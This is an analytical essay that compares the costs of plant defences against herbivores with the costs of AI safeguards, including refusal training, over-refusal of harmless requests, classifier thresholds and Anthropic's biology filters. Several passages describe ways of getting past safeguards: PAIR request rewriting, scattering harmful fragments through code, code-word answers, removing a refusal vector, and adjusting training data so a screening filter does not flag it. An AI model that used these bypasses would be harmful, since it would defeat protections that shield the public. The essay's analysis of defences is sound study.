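In *Direct and ecological costs of resistance to herbivory*, Strauss, Rudgers and colleagues (2002) surveyed existing experiments and found that resistance significantly reduced fitness in 82% of the studies that controlled for genetic background. A 1996 review had found reduced fitness in only a third of studies. Both figures count significant results and don't measure how much fitness fell, and studies that find no reduction may be less likely to be published.

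A later meta-analysis, *The Price of the Induced Defense Against Pests*, combined experiments in which pests fed on the plants, and found losses in growth, photosynthesis and reproduction. The pests caused some of those losses themselves, so the results are of limited use for estimating what a plant loses through defence when there are no pests.

Some experiments found that defences put unattacked plants at no disadvantage, and others found a disadvantage only under certain conditions. In a study that Cipollini and colleagues cite, extra defences reduced the growth of maritime pines only if the soil was short of phosphorus. Glawe and colleagues (2003) point to experiments in which switching on its defences put coyote tobacco at a detectable disadvantage only when it competed with neighbours that had not switched on theirs. In thale cress, however, competition made no difference to the disadvantage.

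Growth and defence do not always trade off. Field mustard bred for hairier leaves flowered later but grew larger and produced more flowers. When milkweed shared its roots with a helpful fungus, its growth and its production of defensive latex changed in parallel, presumably because the fungus affected the supply of nutrients for both. *Meta-analysis of trade-offs among plant antiherbivore defenses* (Koricheva, Nykänen and Gianoli, 2004) looked for a related trade-off, between one defence and another, in 31 studies and found none overall.

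Plants may slow their growth partly through regulation, as well as because they run out of resources. Jasmonic acid directly suppresses genes for growth. Amin (2026), in *Specialized Metabolic Reprogramming in Plant Immunity*, describes maize mutants that make more defensive compounds and also reduce photosynthesis. If regulation causes part of the slowdown, breeders might be able to remove some of it and keep the defence. *Bringing Fundamental Insights* lists this as an opportunity for crop breeding, not as something breeders have already done.

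The same distinction matters for AI. Some of a safeguard's burden comes from a real shortage, since a computer that is running a classifier can't use the same capacity to answer questions. Some comes from crude design, and a company can reduce that part without giving up protection. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier cut fallbacks sharply within two months, which suggests that crude design accounted for much of the original burden.

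### The costs of refusal training

Of all AI safeguards, refusal training has the drawbacks most like those of a permanent plant defence. Each refusal responds to one request, but the training changes the weights that produce every answer, so even someone who only asks for recipes is using the altered model. When nobody is attacking, the model may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or give worse answers to the requests it accepts.

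The simplest refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model further on them until it produces such refusals itself. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) argues that most models learn only shallowly this way, picking up a few stock opening phrases but not why a request is harmful. An attacker who can make the model start its answer differently can often get the rest of the harmful answer. This shallowness could also explain over-refusal, since a model that judges a request by its wording will be suspicious of a programmer who asks how to kill a process.

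To measure over-refusal, researchers put together harmless requests that look harmful and count how many the model refuses. The result means little without a second test on harmful requests, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Even then, the score is easy to misread:

- Many tests detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Yeo and colleagues use this method for over-refusal, although they reject it for judging attacks, because an answer without such a phrase may still not comply. For the same reason, the method misses evasive answers, so the true rate may be higher.
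- The score applies only to requests that look suspicious. If a model refuses 10% of them, and they make up 1% of harmless traffic, it refuses one harmless request in a thousand.
- A fallback does not count as a refusal. A user whose harmless question goes to a weaker model gets an answer, but maybe not the answer they were paying for.

A test built on trick words like "kill" also becomes less informative once developers have trained their models on similar examples, so a good score on an old test is weak evidence about a new model.

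Yeo and colleagues tried to reduce both successful attacks and over-refusal by training models to write out what the user seems to want before answering. The training set had only 100 disguised harmful requests, plus 500 harmless ones to keep the model useful. The researchers avoided having the model label each request as safe or harmful, because one wrong label could lead directly to a wrong refusal.

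Yeo and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. One of the attacks, PAIR, rewrites a harmful request over several rounds to make it more persuasive. It succeeded on 88% of requests against the ordinary Llama model, 98% after more conventional refusal training, and 19% after the new training. On GPT-4.1 mini, the new training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 40%. They report that the models kept their general abilities and refused fewer harmless requests than models with competing defences.

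So a developer can add more refusal training and get no protection from it against a determined attacker, although the conventional training did help against some simpler attacks. The better method makes each answer take a little longer, because the model writes its analysis of intent on every request, including the recipes. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

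The researchers also had to work around OpenAI's automatic screening of the data that customers use to train its models. They doubled the ratio of harmless to harmful examples to make the screening less likely to flag their set. The safeguard hindered an attempt to make the model safer, much as tomato hairs harm the plant by killing its allies.

### Changing every answer or only the flagged ones

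Engineers can also make a model more likely to refuse without retraining it. Yeo and colleagues mention that attackers who have a model's weights can switch off its refusals by manipulating a single "refusal vector", a direction in the model's internal activations. A defender can instead add the vector, either on every input (a permanent defence) or only when a detector flags the input (a triggered one).

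Suppose the push lowers the value of a harmless answer by *q*. Constant steering then loses *q* on every harmless request. Steering only on flagged inputs loses *fq* on average, where *f* is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags by mistake, and it also takes compute to run the detector. If *f* is 1%, the loss of quality is a hundredth as large. Constant steering can still be better if the detector misses enough attacks. But an engineer who steers only flagged inputs can push much harder, because a push that is always on has to stay weak enough for ordinary users to tolerate.

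*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that fall into two similar groups, although none adds a refusal vector. Some change how the model handles every request, which often lowers the quality of its answers. Others look for harmful content and block it, which leaves most answers unchanged but leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests stopped across seven kinds of jailbreak, on two small open models from 2024.

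| Defence | What it does | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 31% | 12% |
| ICD | Adds examples of refusals to the prompt | 34% | 19% |
| SafeDecoding | Uses a safety-trained model to help choose the start of the answer | 33% | 19% |
| DRO | Adds a trained safety prompt | 38% | 29% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to the prompt several times | 44% | 26% |
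| RobustAligned | Removes random parts of the request and checks the output | 62% | 47% |
| SelfEval | Has the model judge its own answer | 80% | 94% |
| Backtranslation | Has the model guess the worst request that could have led to the answer | 86% | 75% |
| SafeProbing | Checks the answer for harm while the model writes it | 95% | 98% |

ICD, SafeDecoding, DRO and SmoothLLM alter every request, which burdens every user, yet they did only modestly better against these attacks than no defence. The exact ranking deserves some caution because Zhao and colleagues invented SafeProbing, but the gap between methods that alter requests and methods that detect attacks is large on both models.

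SafeProbing also prevents safety training from making the answers worse, because the original model writes them and a specially trained copy only checks them. At a random fifth of the steps in writing an answer, the system adds the words "Note that this is" to the text so far, and the copy measures how likely the continuation "illegal and unethical" would be. If it is likely enough, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal. This is about as close as AI engineering gets to a plant that defends itself without slowing its growth, though the extra checks take time.

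Detection does concentrate the remaining burden on fewer people. A small loss of quality on every answer affects all users slightly, but the chance of a false alarm varies between users, even if the overall rate is 1%. Most people will never trigger the filter, while a toxicologist may trigger it every day.

### Warnings that people stop reading

A plant could release the scents that attract its attackers' predators all the time, instead of only when it is being eaten. This would waste resources, and the defence would probably stop working too. Predators learn which scents lead to food, and Cipollini and colleagues explain that they would probably learn to ignore a scent that was present whether or not there was prey.

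AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can have the same problem when they ask the user to approve every action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. If each approval takes five seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes a day on them and sees a harmful action roughly once every 50 days. By the time one appears, the user has probably stopped reading carefully.

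Now suppose the agent asks only about the riskiest 2% of actions, and these include nine-tenths of the harmful ones. The user gets four prompts a day, and about one in 220 concerns a harmful action. This system misses the other tenth of harmful actions, but it still stops more of them overall if the user is at least 12% more likely to catch a harmful action when prompts are rare. That seems easy to achieve, although the numbers are invented and the argument depends on the agent being able to tell which actions are risky.

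Users may stop paying attention to approval prompts even sooner than predators start ignoring a useless scent, because each prompt gets in the way of the task the user wants to finish, whereas a predator wants to find the insect.

### Withholding a model

The costliest permanent safeguard is not to release the model at all. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. (The training delay in the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is a separate measure.)

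The pause applies to new models, so users lose the difference between the new model and the best one they can already get. A user loses the same thing in a fallback, so withholding a model amounts to a fallback for everyone on every request. If users lose about the same amount in each affected session, they lose more than 20 times as much when a model is withheld as when it is released with filters like Fable 5's at launch, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

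Holding the model back is worthwhile only if the filters let through a great deal of harm, or a small chance of something catastrophic. Anthropic's condition for ending the pause fits this reasoning. As the filters improve, holding the model back prevents less additional harm, while users lose as much as before or more.

Withholding a model also sacrifices some safety. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and a withheld model can't help most defenders. He also thinks a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Like a defended tobacco plant among undefended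 neighbours, the company bears an opportunity cost, which would shrink if every developer had to hold back at the same time. Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would, among other things, pace the frontier of AI.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks much more restraint is necessary. He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. The disagreement is partly about which danger the restraint is meant to protect against. A pause on general release keeps a model away from customers who would misuse it, but it does not protect anyone from a model that behaves dangerously inside the company that built it.

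## Choosing the signal and the threshold

The calculations so far mostly assume that a triggered defence fires during attacks and stays off the rest of the time. Real cues are less reliable. A plant can pick up airborne chemicals from a wounded neighbour, but the insects may never reach it, and other insects may arrive without any warning. A question about nerve toxins may come from a pharmacology student or from a poisoner. Every triggered defence therefore produces some false alarms, where it fires without an attack, and some misses, where it fails to fire during one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

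Error management theory predicts that when one kind of error does more harm than another, natural selection favours organisms that often make the less harmful error to avoid the more harmful one. Orrock, Sih and colleagues (2015) apply the theory to plants in *Error management in plant allocation to herbivore defense*. Engineers design smoke detectors on the same principle, accepting false alarms from burnt toast because missing a fire can be fatal. A plant that often defends itself when nothing is attacking it may therefore be well adapted.

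### A rule for the threshold

The rule uses the likelihood ratio of a cue, which is how common that strength of cue is when herbivores attack, divided by how common it is when they don't. If a certain concentration of a neighbour's chemicals is three times as common before attacks as at other times, its likelihood ratio is 3. According to Orrock and colleagues, a plant should defend itself when the likelihood ratio exceeds

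P(no attack)/P(attack) × (value of correct rest + cost of false alarm)/(value of correct defence + cost of miss).

The formula comes from comparing what the plant gains and loses by defending. If an attack is coming, the gain is the value of a correct defence plus the avoided harm of a miss. If no attack is coming, the loss is the value of correctly resting plus the harm of a false alarm. Once the plant has received the cue, the odds of an attack are the likelihood ratio multiplied by P(attack)/P(no attack). Defending is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the gain, exceed the loss. Rearranging this condition gives the formula.

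So a defence should require stronger evidence when attacks are rare and weaker evidence when missing an attack would do more harm. Orrock and colleagues predict that seedlings, which can die from modest damage, should respond to weaker cues than large trees, which can lose some leaves with little effect on their fitness. A plant surrounded by strong competitors should wait for stronger evidence, because unnecessary defence sets it back further. They propose ways to test these predictions, such as giving plants the same dose of snail mucus with and without competitors, but they report no new experiments. The formula describes what a perfectly adapted plant would do, and real plants may follow it only loosely.

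### How costly misses make a trigger nearly permanent

In Orrock and colleagues' worked example, the strength of the cue follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 when there are no herbivores and a mean of 6 when there are. The standard deviation is 2 in both cases, so the curves overlap a lot. Attack and no attack are equally likely, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions count as zero. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at strength *x* is then (*x* − 5)/2, and the formula gives a cutoff of

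5 − 2 ln(cost of miss/cost of false alarm).

The table shows the cutoff and the resulting errors for three cost ratios.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best cutoff | False alarms, as a share of occasions without herbivores | Misses, as a share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9.6 | 0.3% | 96% |
| Equal | 5 | 31% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.4 | 96% | 0.3% |

When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the plant should defend itself on 96% of the occasions when no attack is coming. A triggered defence is then barely better than a permanent one. Its average loss is 0.495 per occasion, compared with 0.5 for a permanent defence, so even a small added loss from running the detector would cancel the benefit. When the two errors are equally bad, the triggered defence loses only 0.31 on average and is clearly better than a permanent one.

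Orrock and colleagues claim that permanent defences minimise losses from missed attacks, while triggered defences minimise losses from false alarms. One way to read this is that a permanent defence is in effect a triggered defence with a threshold so low that every cue passes. They think permanent defence is most justified when a plant has no information to help predict the first attack. After the first bite, a false alarm becomes unlikely because little else resembles being eaten.

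The claim is generally true, but the threshold matters as much as whether a defence is triggered or permanent. A triggered defence produces nearly as many false alarms as a permanent one if its cutoff is 0.4, and is nearly the same as having no defence if its cutoff is 9.6.

### Rare attacks and enormous harm

Attacks on AI systems are much rarer than attacks in this example, and the worst misses do much more harm. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack and a miss does 100,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The rarity of attacks raises the required likelihood ratio by a factor of about 100,000, and the harm from a miss lowers it by the same factor, so the best cutoff returns to about 5. A filter with the same weak cue would block about 31% of harmless requests and miss about 31% of attacks.

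Out of ten million requests, 100 would be attacks. The filter would stop 69 of them and block about 3.1 million harmless requests. With this cue and these costs, no other threshold would give the company a better result. Blocking everything or blocking nothing would cost about 60% more.

Suppose engineers find a better cue, whose mean is 4 for harmless requests and 14 for attacks, with the same standard deviation of 2. The best cutoff is midway, at 9. The table compares using this cue with raising the cutoff on the weak cue until it produces equally few false alarms.

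| Cue | Cutoff | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (means 4 and 6) | 5 | 31% | 31% |
| Weak, with a higher cutoff | 9 | 0.6% | 93% |
| Strong (means 4 and 14) | 9 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed threats, and lowering it does the opposite. A better signal reduces both errors. A company can always raise the threshold quickly to annoy fewer users, but if its signal is weak, it loses most of its protection.

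Even the filter with the strong cue would block about 62,000 harmless requests in ten million, more than 600 for every attack it stopped, so a blocked user would almost certainly be innocent. The filter would still be worth having at these levels of harm, so many complaints from innocent users do not prove that the threshold is wrong.

A better cue also makes it less important to know exactly how harmful a miss would be. The two estimates of harm from a biological attack mentioned earlier differed by a factor of a thousand. With the weak cue, making a miss a thousand times more harmful lowers the best cutoff by almost 14 units, so that practically everything is blocked. With the strong cue, it lowers the cutoff by less than 3 units and raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.6% to 13%, which is still a big disagreement but one that people could negotiate over.

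Real classifier scores do not form two neat bell curves, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the two groups of scores overlap. Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards are still a useful test case, because Anthropic started with an extremely low threshold and has publicly explained why it did so and what it changed.

### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the company launched the model on 9 June 2026, it widened the block to most questions about biology and chemistry and sent those questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives two reasons for no longer relying on the narrow block: well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific work.

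One of Anthropic's tests involved a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes another exercise, in which biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence for rice crops against an engineered fungus. Three teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can make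 up for missing expertise, which is what someone trying to build a weapon would lack. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons, though it found this much harder to judge than for earlier models.

These results raise the estimated harm from a miss, so the formula gives a lower threshold. Anthropic also wanted to launch sooner, so it put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, calling the approach "deliberately more conservative". In August, Anthropic said that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

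The fallback also makes a low threshold easier to justify, because it reduces the loss from a false alarm in the formula to the difference between the two models' answers. It helps developers who build their own products on the model less. Anthropic's programming interface blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback, so the same false alarm can be much worse for a developer than for someone using the app.

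### The safety margin

A diagram in Anthropic's August post illustrates the low threshold by arranging biology requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests lie in the middle, with a safety margin of very likely harmless requests on their benign side. The classifier blocks everything on the harmful side of a boundary, which at launch was far enough towards the benign end to block requests that were almost certainly harmless.

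The formula explains why a defender might want such a margin. In the worked example, where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the plant should respond to any cue between 0.4 and 5, even though these cues are more likely to occur without herbivores than with them. They are evidence of safety, but too weak to justify risking a miss.

But this reasoning does not cover the simplest questions. Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause disease) without switching to the weaker model. The weaker model then answers the question, so an attacker loses nothing and the block prevents no harm. By the formula, the block is not justified at any threshold. The only good reason to block such a question is that the classifier cannot yet tell it apart from a dangerous one. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that teaching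 a classifier exactly what is in scope takes time and repeated attempts.

### Complaints about false alarms

Users noticed the low threshold immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions when Anthropic launched the model, which it was promoting for drug discovery. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but considers Anthropic within its rights and intellectually consistent.

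Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Long tasks are especially likely to be interrupted because the classifiers check everything the model reads. If each check had a 0.6% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, a task with 100 checks would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Checks within one task are probably far from independent, so the real figure would be lower for most users and higher for the few whose work is close to what the safeguards are meant to block.

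False alarms also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when outside testers used Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 replaced the model being tested on any prompt that the classifiers flagged. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's decision to prioritize avoiding misses. It argues that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was to use Opus for everything, since Anthropic would not have released the model without the safeguards. This is a good argument for launching Fable 5 with a crude classifier instead of holding it back, but a weaker one for the particular threshold, because Anthropic could have launched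 with the same classifier and a somewhat higher cutoff. Whether that would have been better depends on how many attacks the higher cutoff would have let through. The essay says that better classifiers are badly needed, because the biology classifiers affect so much.

### The August retraining

Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for the rules that define what a classifier should block and what it should allow. Over several weeks, it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. The company says that users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology they are studying, and that healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical work. It also changed the fallback model for biology from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Opus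 5, which makes each remaining false alarm less harmful to the user.

Anthropic's main published figure, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, does not by itself show whether the cue improved or the threshold rose. With the earlier weak cue and its cutoff at 5, a company could cut false alarms by 85% just by raising the cutoff to about 7.4, but misses would rise from 31% to about 75%. It could also get the same cut with no extra misses by improving the cue until the two means were about 4.4 units apart instead of 2, and users would notice no difference between the two changes.

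Anthropic also describes the 85% cut in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be accurate if nearly everything the old classifier blocked was harmless and elementary, or if blocks on more advanced requests fell by a similar share. Otherwise, one of the descriptions is imprecise.

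Only a miss rate could settle the matter, and Anthropic doesn't give one. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The company has been much more open about cybersecurity. For the June launch, it reported that over 1,000 hours of outside attempts produced no universal jailbreak (one that removes the safeguards across the board), and that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful one-message requests in an outside test. The system card has a section on robustness tests for the cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent section for biology.

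Anthropic cannot measure the miss rate from its traffic, because a missed attack looks like an ordinary conversation. It could, however, run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful questions and publish the percentage each one missed, without revealing the questions. There may be good reason not to publish these results, since a high miss rate would encourage attackers.

My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it treated the missing figure as a sign of failure.

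Questions about a blood test use very different language from questions about altering a virus, so a retrained classifier could plausibly allow more of the first while flagging almost as many of the second. A better cue probably explains much of the improvement, but the published evidence does not rule out that the classifier now misses more harmful requests.

Anthropic accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses when it trained a cybersecurity classifier after the June bypass report. In September, however, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. A company can therefore reduce its false alarms without changing the cue or the threshold, by deciding to allow something it used to block.

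### When two people ask the same question

The August update left dual-use research blocked, and this is where a better classifier may help least.

Anthropic gives two examples of good uses that are hard to tell apart from bad ones. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about either task could look the same whether it came from a drug company or someone planning a poisoning. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

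Suppose an attacker copies a vaccine researcher's request word for word. Any classifier that reads only the text must give both requests the same score. If attackers always write exactly as researchers do, every request has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the two groups have identical score distributions. The decision then depends only on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, so the company must either block everyone who asks or block nobody. If a missed attack would do enough harm, the best available policy is to block the topic permanently.

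Orrock and colleagues describe a similar trap for plants. A newly arrived herbivore may give off a cue like that of a native species that does little damage. A plant that evolved alongside the native species may then fail to defend itself, even if the newcomer is devastating. The plant's threshold is correct for the herbivores its ancestors met, but the cue no longer distinguishes dangerous herbivores from harmless ones.

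Legitimate and harmful projects rarely involve exactly the same requests. Someone growing a virus for a vaccine will eventually ask about things a weapon maker has no use for, and vice versa, so a long project gives classifiers more evidence than a single question does. But an attacker can choose what to show the model and can split the work so that each conversation looks innocent.

The overlap also affects how to interpret Anthropic's error rates. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it is meant to block. Dual-use research is within that scope, so blocking a legitimate virologist's question about it counts as correct under this definition. For Orrock and colleagues, a false alarm is any defence without an attack, which would include the virologist's blocked question. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable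 5.1* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That can be true even if the classifier blocks a large share of a virologist's work questions.

A company needs another cue, such as identity or account history, to distinguish between people who send the same text. Anthropic uses identity when it gives vetted life scientists looser safeguards. Plants also receive different cues, and Orrock and colleagues expect them to respond more strongly to physical damage and herbivore saliva than to chemicals from a wounded neighbour, because damage and saliva are better evidence of an attack.

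Identity is also an imperfect cue. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around controls meant to keep users in certain parts of the world off Claude. The title of Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) indicates that some of the people involved were scientists, so a check that only confirmed someone's profession could have let them through. These cases show that the attack rate in biology is above zero, but they give little indication of how far above, because they include only the attempts that Anthropic detected.

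Fable 5.2, the latest version, was released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology questions still go to a less capable model, Opus 5 by default, and researchers whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards.

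## Cheap defences first, costly ones later

A defender with several defences can set a different threshold for each. It can switch on a defence that uses few resources at the first sign of trouble and hold back one that uses more until the attack gets worse. Wan, Yi and colleagues (2025) call this the "cheaper first hypothesis" in *Plants respond to herbivory through sequential induction of cheaper defenses*. They tested it on common ragweed, an annual weed from North America that now grows across much of China.

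Ecologists had seen hints of such an order before. In one species of acacia, the cyanide in the leaves rises steadily as browsing animals do more damage, but the spines grow longer only after the damage passes a higher level. Few studies had checked whether defences that take fewer resources come first, and almost all the evidence that they do came from animals.

### Six defences in common ragweed

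Wan and colleagues measured six traits. Chlorogenic acid, kaempferol and rutin are small molecules that deter or poison insects. Trichomes are leaf hairs that obstruct insects. Tannins and lignin are large polymers; tannins make a leaf harder to digest, and lignin makes it tougher. The researchers expected trichomes, tannins and lignin to reduce the plant's growth more than the small molecules would.

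The researchers first checked that the traits work as defences, using 216 plants from 12 populations around the city of Wuhan. They took a pair of leaves from each plant, measured the traits in one and fed the other to a caterpillar, a beetle or a grasshopper. Every trait was associated with slower growth or less feeding in at least one insect after they controlled for the other five traits. When they analysed each trait separately, chlorogenic acid worked against all three insects and kaempferol only against the caterpillar.

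To estimate how much the defences reduced growth, they raised 1,200 plants, 100 from each population, in a greenhouse that kept insects out, and harvested and weighed them after seven weeks. Plants with more of the small molecules were no lighter than the rest, but plants with more trichomes (hairs), tannins or lignin were lighter. A roughly ninefold increase in trichomes was associated with a loss of almost half the biomass.

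These are correlations, so they are weaker evidence of cost than Baldwin's hormone treatments of wild tobacco. A ragweed plant that stayed small for some other reason might also have small leaves with densely packed hairs. The researchers also had to use weight as a stand-in for seed production, because ragweed pollen is a strong allergen and they harvested the plants before they flowered. Bass points out that a sheltered greenhouse also hides the costs that come from competitors and other species.

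The main experiment used 12 species of leaf-chewing insects: four caterpillars, four beetles, and four grasshoppers or related insects. Wan and colleagues put each species on caged plants at seven densities, with 18 plants per density, for a total of 1,512 plants across all species. The damage ranged from none to the loss of every leaf. The insects fed for two days, and about ten days later the researchers measured the six traits in newly grown leaves.

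They then fitted a straight line and a breakpoint curve, which stayed flat at first and then rose, to each trait's response to each insect. They accepted the breakpoint curve only if two separate statistical criteria favoured it. Wherever an insect raised the small molecules, the straight line fitted best, so these compounds increased from the slightest damage. Trichomes, tannins and lignin began to increase only after the plant had lost between 29.4% and 52.5% of its leaf area, depending on the trait and the insect.

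Most earlier experiments could not have shown this, because they compared damaged plants with undamaged ones at a single level of damage. Bass explains that an ecologist who tested only light damage would conclude that the hairs are a permanent defence that never responds to damage, while one who tested only heavy damage would conclude that hairs and small molecules respond alike.

"First" here means at a lower level of damage, not at an earlier time. Each plant in the experiment was fed on once and measured once, so the experiment did not show any single plant adding defences in sequence. The defences would appear in that order over time only if damage builds up gradually, as it does when a few caterpillars settle on a plant. In that case the small molecules may stop the attack before damage reaches a third of the leaf area, and the plant never has to grow the hairs.

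### Whether cost explains the order

Wan and colleagues rule out the possibility that hairs and polymers show this pattern because they take longer to build, rather than because they cost more. Every plant had the same time to respond, whatever its damage. Their argument seems sound, since slow building would be more likely to produce a weak response at every level of damage than no response up to a breakpoint.

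The small molecules might also respond earlier because they protect better. In theory, among traits of similar cost, the more effective ones should come first. For the grasshopper, the early traits tended to be more effective than the late ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). There was no such difference for the caterpillar or the beetle, so effectiveness probably isn't the main explanation, though it may contribute.

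How well a trait protects against an insect does seem to influence whether the trait responds to that insect at all. None of the four beetles raised the plant's rutin, and rutin did not protect leaves against the one beetle in the feeding test. Tannins rarely responded to grasshoppers and their relatives, and did not protect leaves against the grasshopper in the test. A ragweed plant may therefore recognise what is eating it and leave out defences that would not help. Only trichomes responded to all 12 insects.

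Reversibility is another possible explanation, and it is harder to exclude. Wan and colleagues describe hairs as less recyclable than small molecules, meaning that the plant cannot easily take the materials back. A plant can benefit from waiting for strong evidence before it builds a defence it can't undo, even if that defence initially takes no more resources than others. The six traits fall into two groups that differ in size, resources required and probably reversibility, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

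The researchers had only enough insects and space to use plants from one population in the main experiment. They chose one of the seven populations, out of 12, whose costs matched the overall pattern. A comparison with the other five would have been a sharper test, because if cost sets the order, a trait with a low cost in one of those populations should respond there to light damage.

The study also left out the dominant herbivore in its ragweed populations, which a field survey had identified as a specialist leaf beetle, *Ophraella communa*. Wan and colleagues excluded specialists because some of ragweed's defences, especially chlorogenic acid, help them find the plant and stimulate them to feed and lay eggs. Excluding them was a sensible way to keep the experiment interpretable, but these effects mean that ragweed's quickest response may harm the plant when the beetle attacks. Bass adds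 that dominant herbivores probably exert the strongest natural selection on defences, so an account of how the order evolved needs to include the beetle.

The experiment is good evidence that plants in one population do not produce their resource-intensive defences until damage is severe, whichever of 12 generalist insects attacks them. It is weaker evidence that these defences come later because of the resources they require.

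### How Anthropic's classifiers became a cascade

AI companies adopted a similar order because of the computing their safeguards required. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were two models trained on artificial examples written to fit a constitution. One classifier read the user's prompt and the other read the model's answer. Together they added 23% to the computing the service needed and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

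Testers then found two ways around them, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. Each fragment was harmless on its own, so the prompt classifier did not flag them. Or the attacker could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer classifier did not flag the answer. These tricks made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

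The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Code words are much easier to spot next to the instruction to use them. But this classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, and it had to run on every conversation. The cascade aimed to give the same protection while running the large classifier on only a few conversations.

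The final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, works in these steps:

1. While the model writes, a probe scores each token (a word or part of a word).
2. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so that one odd word can't set it off.
3. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the main classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
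4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the main classifier a weight of 0.45.
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses. This happened in 0.05% of traffic during a month's trial that ended on 1 January 2026.

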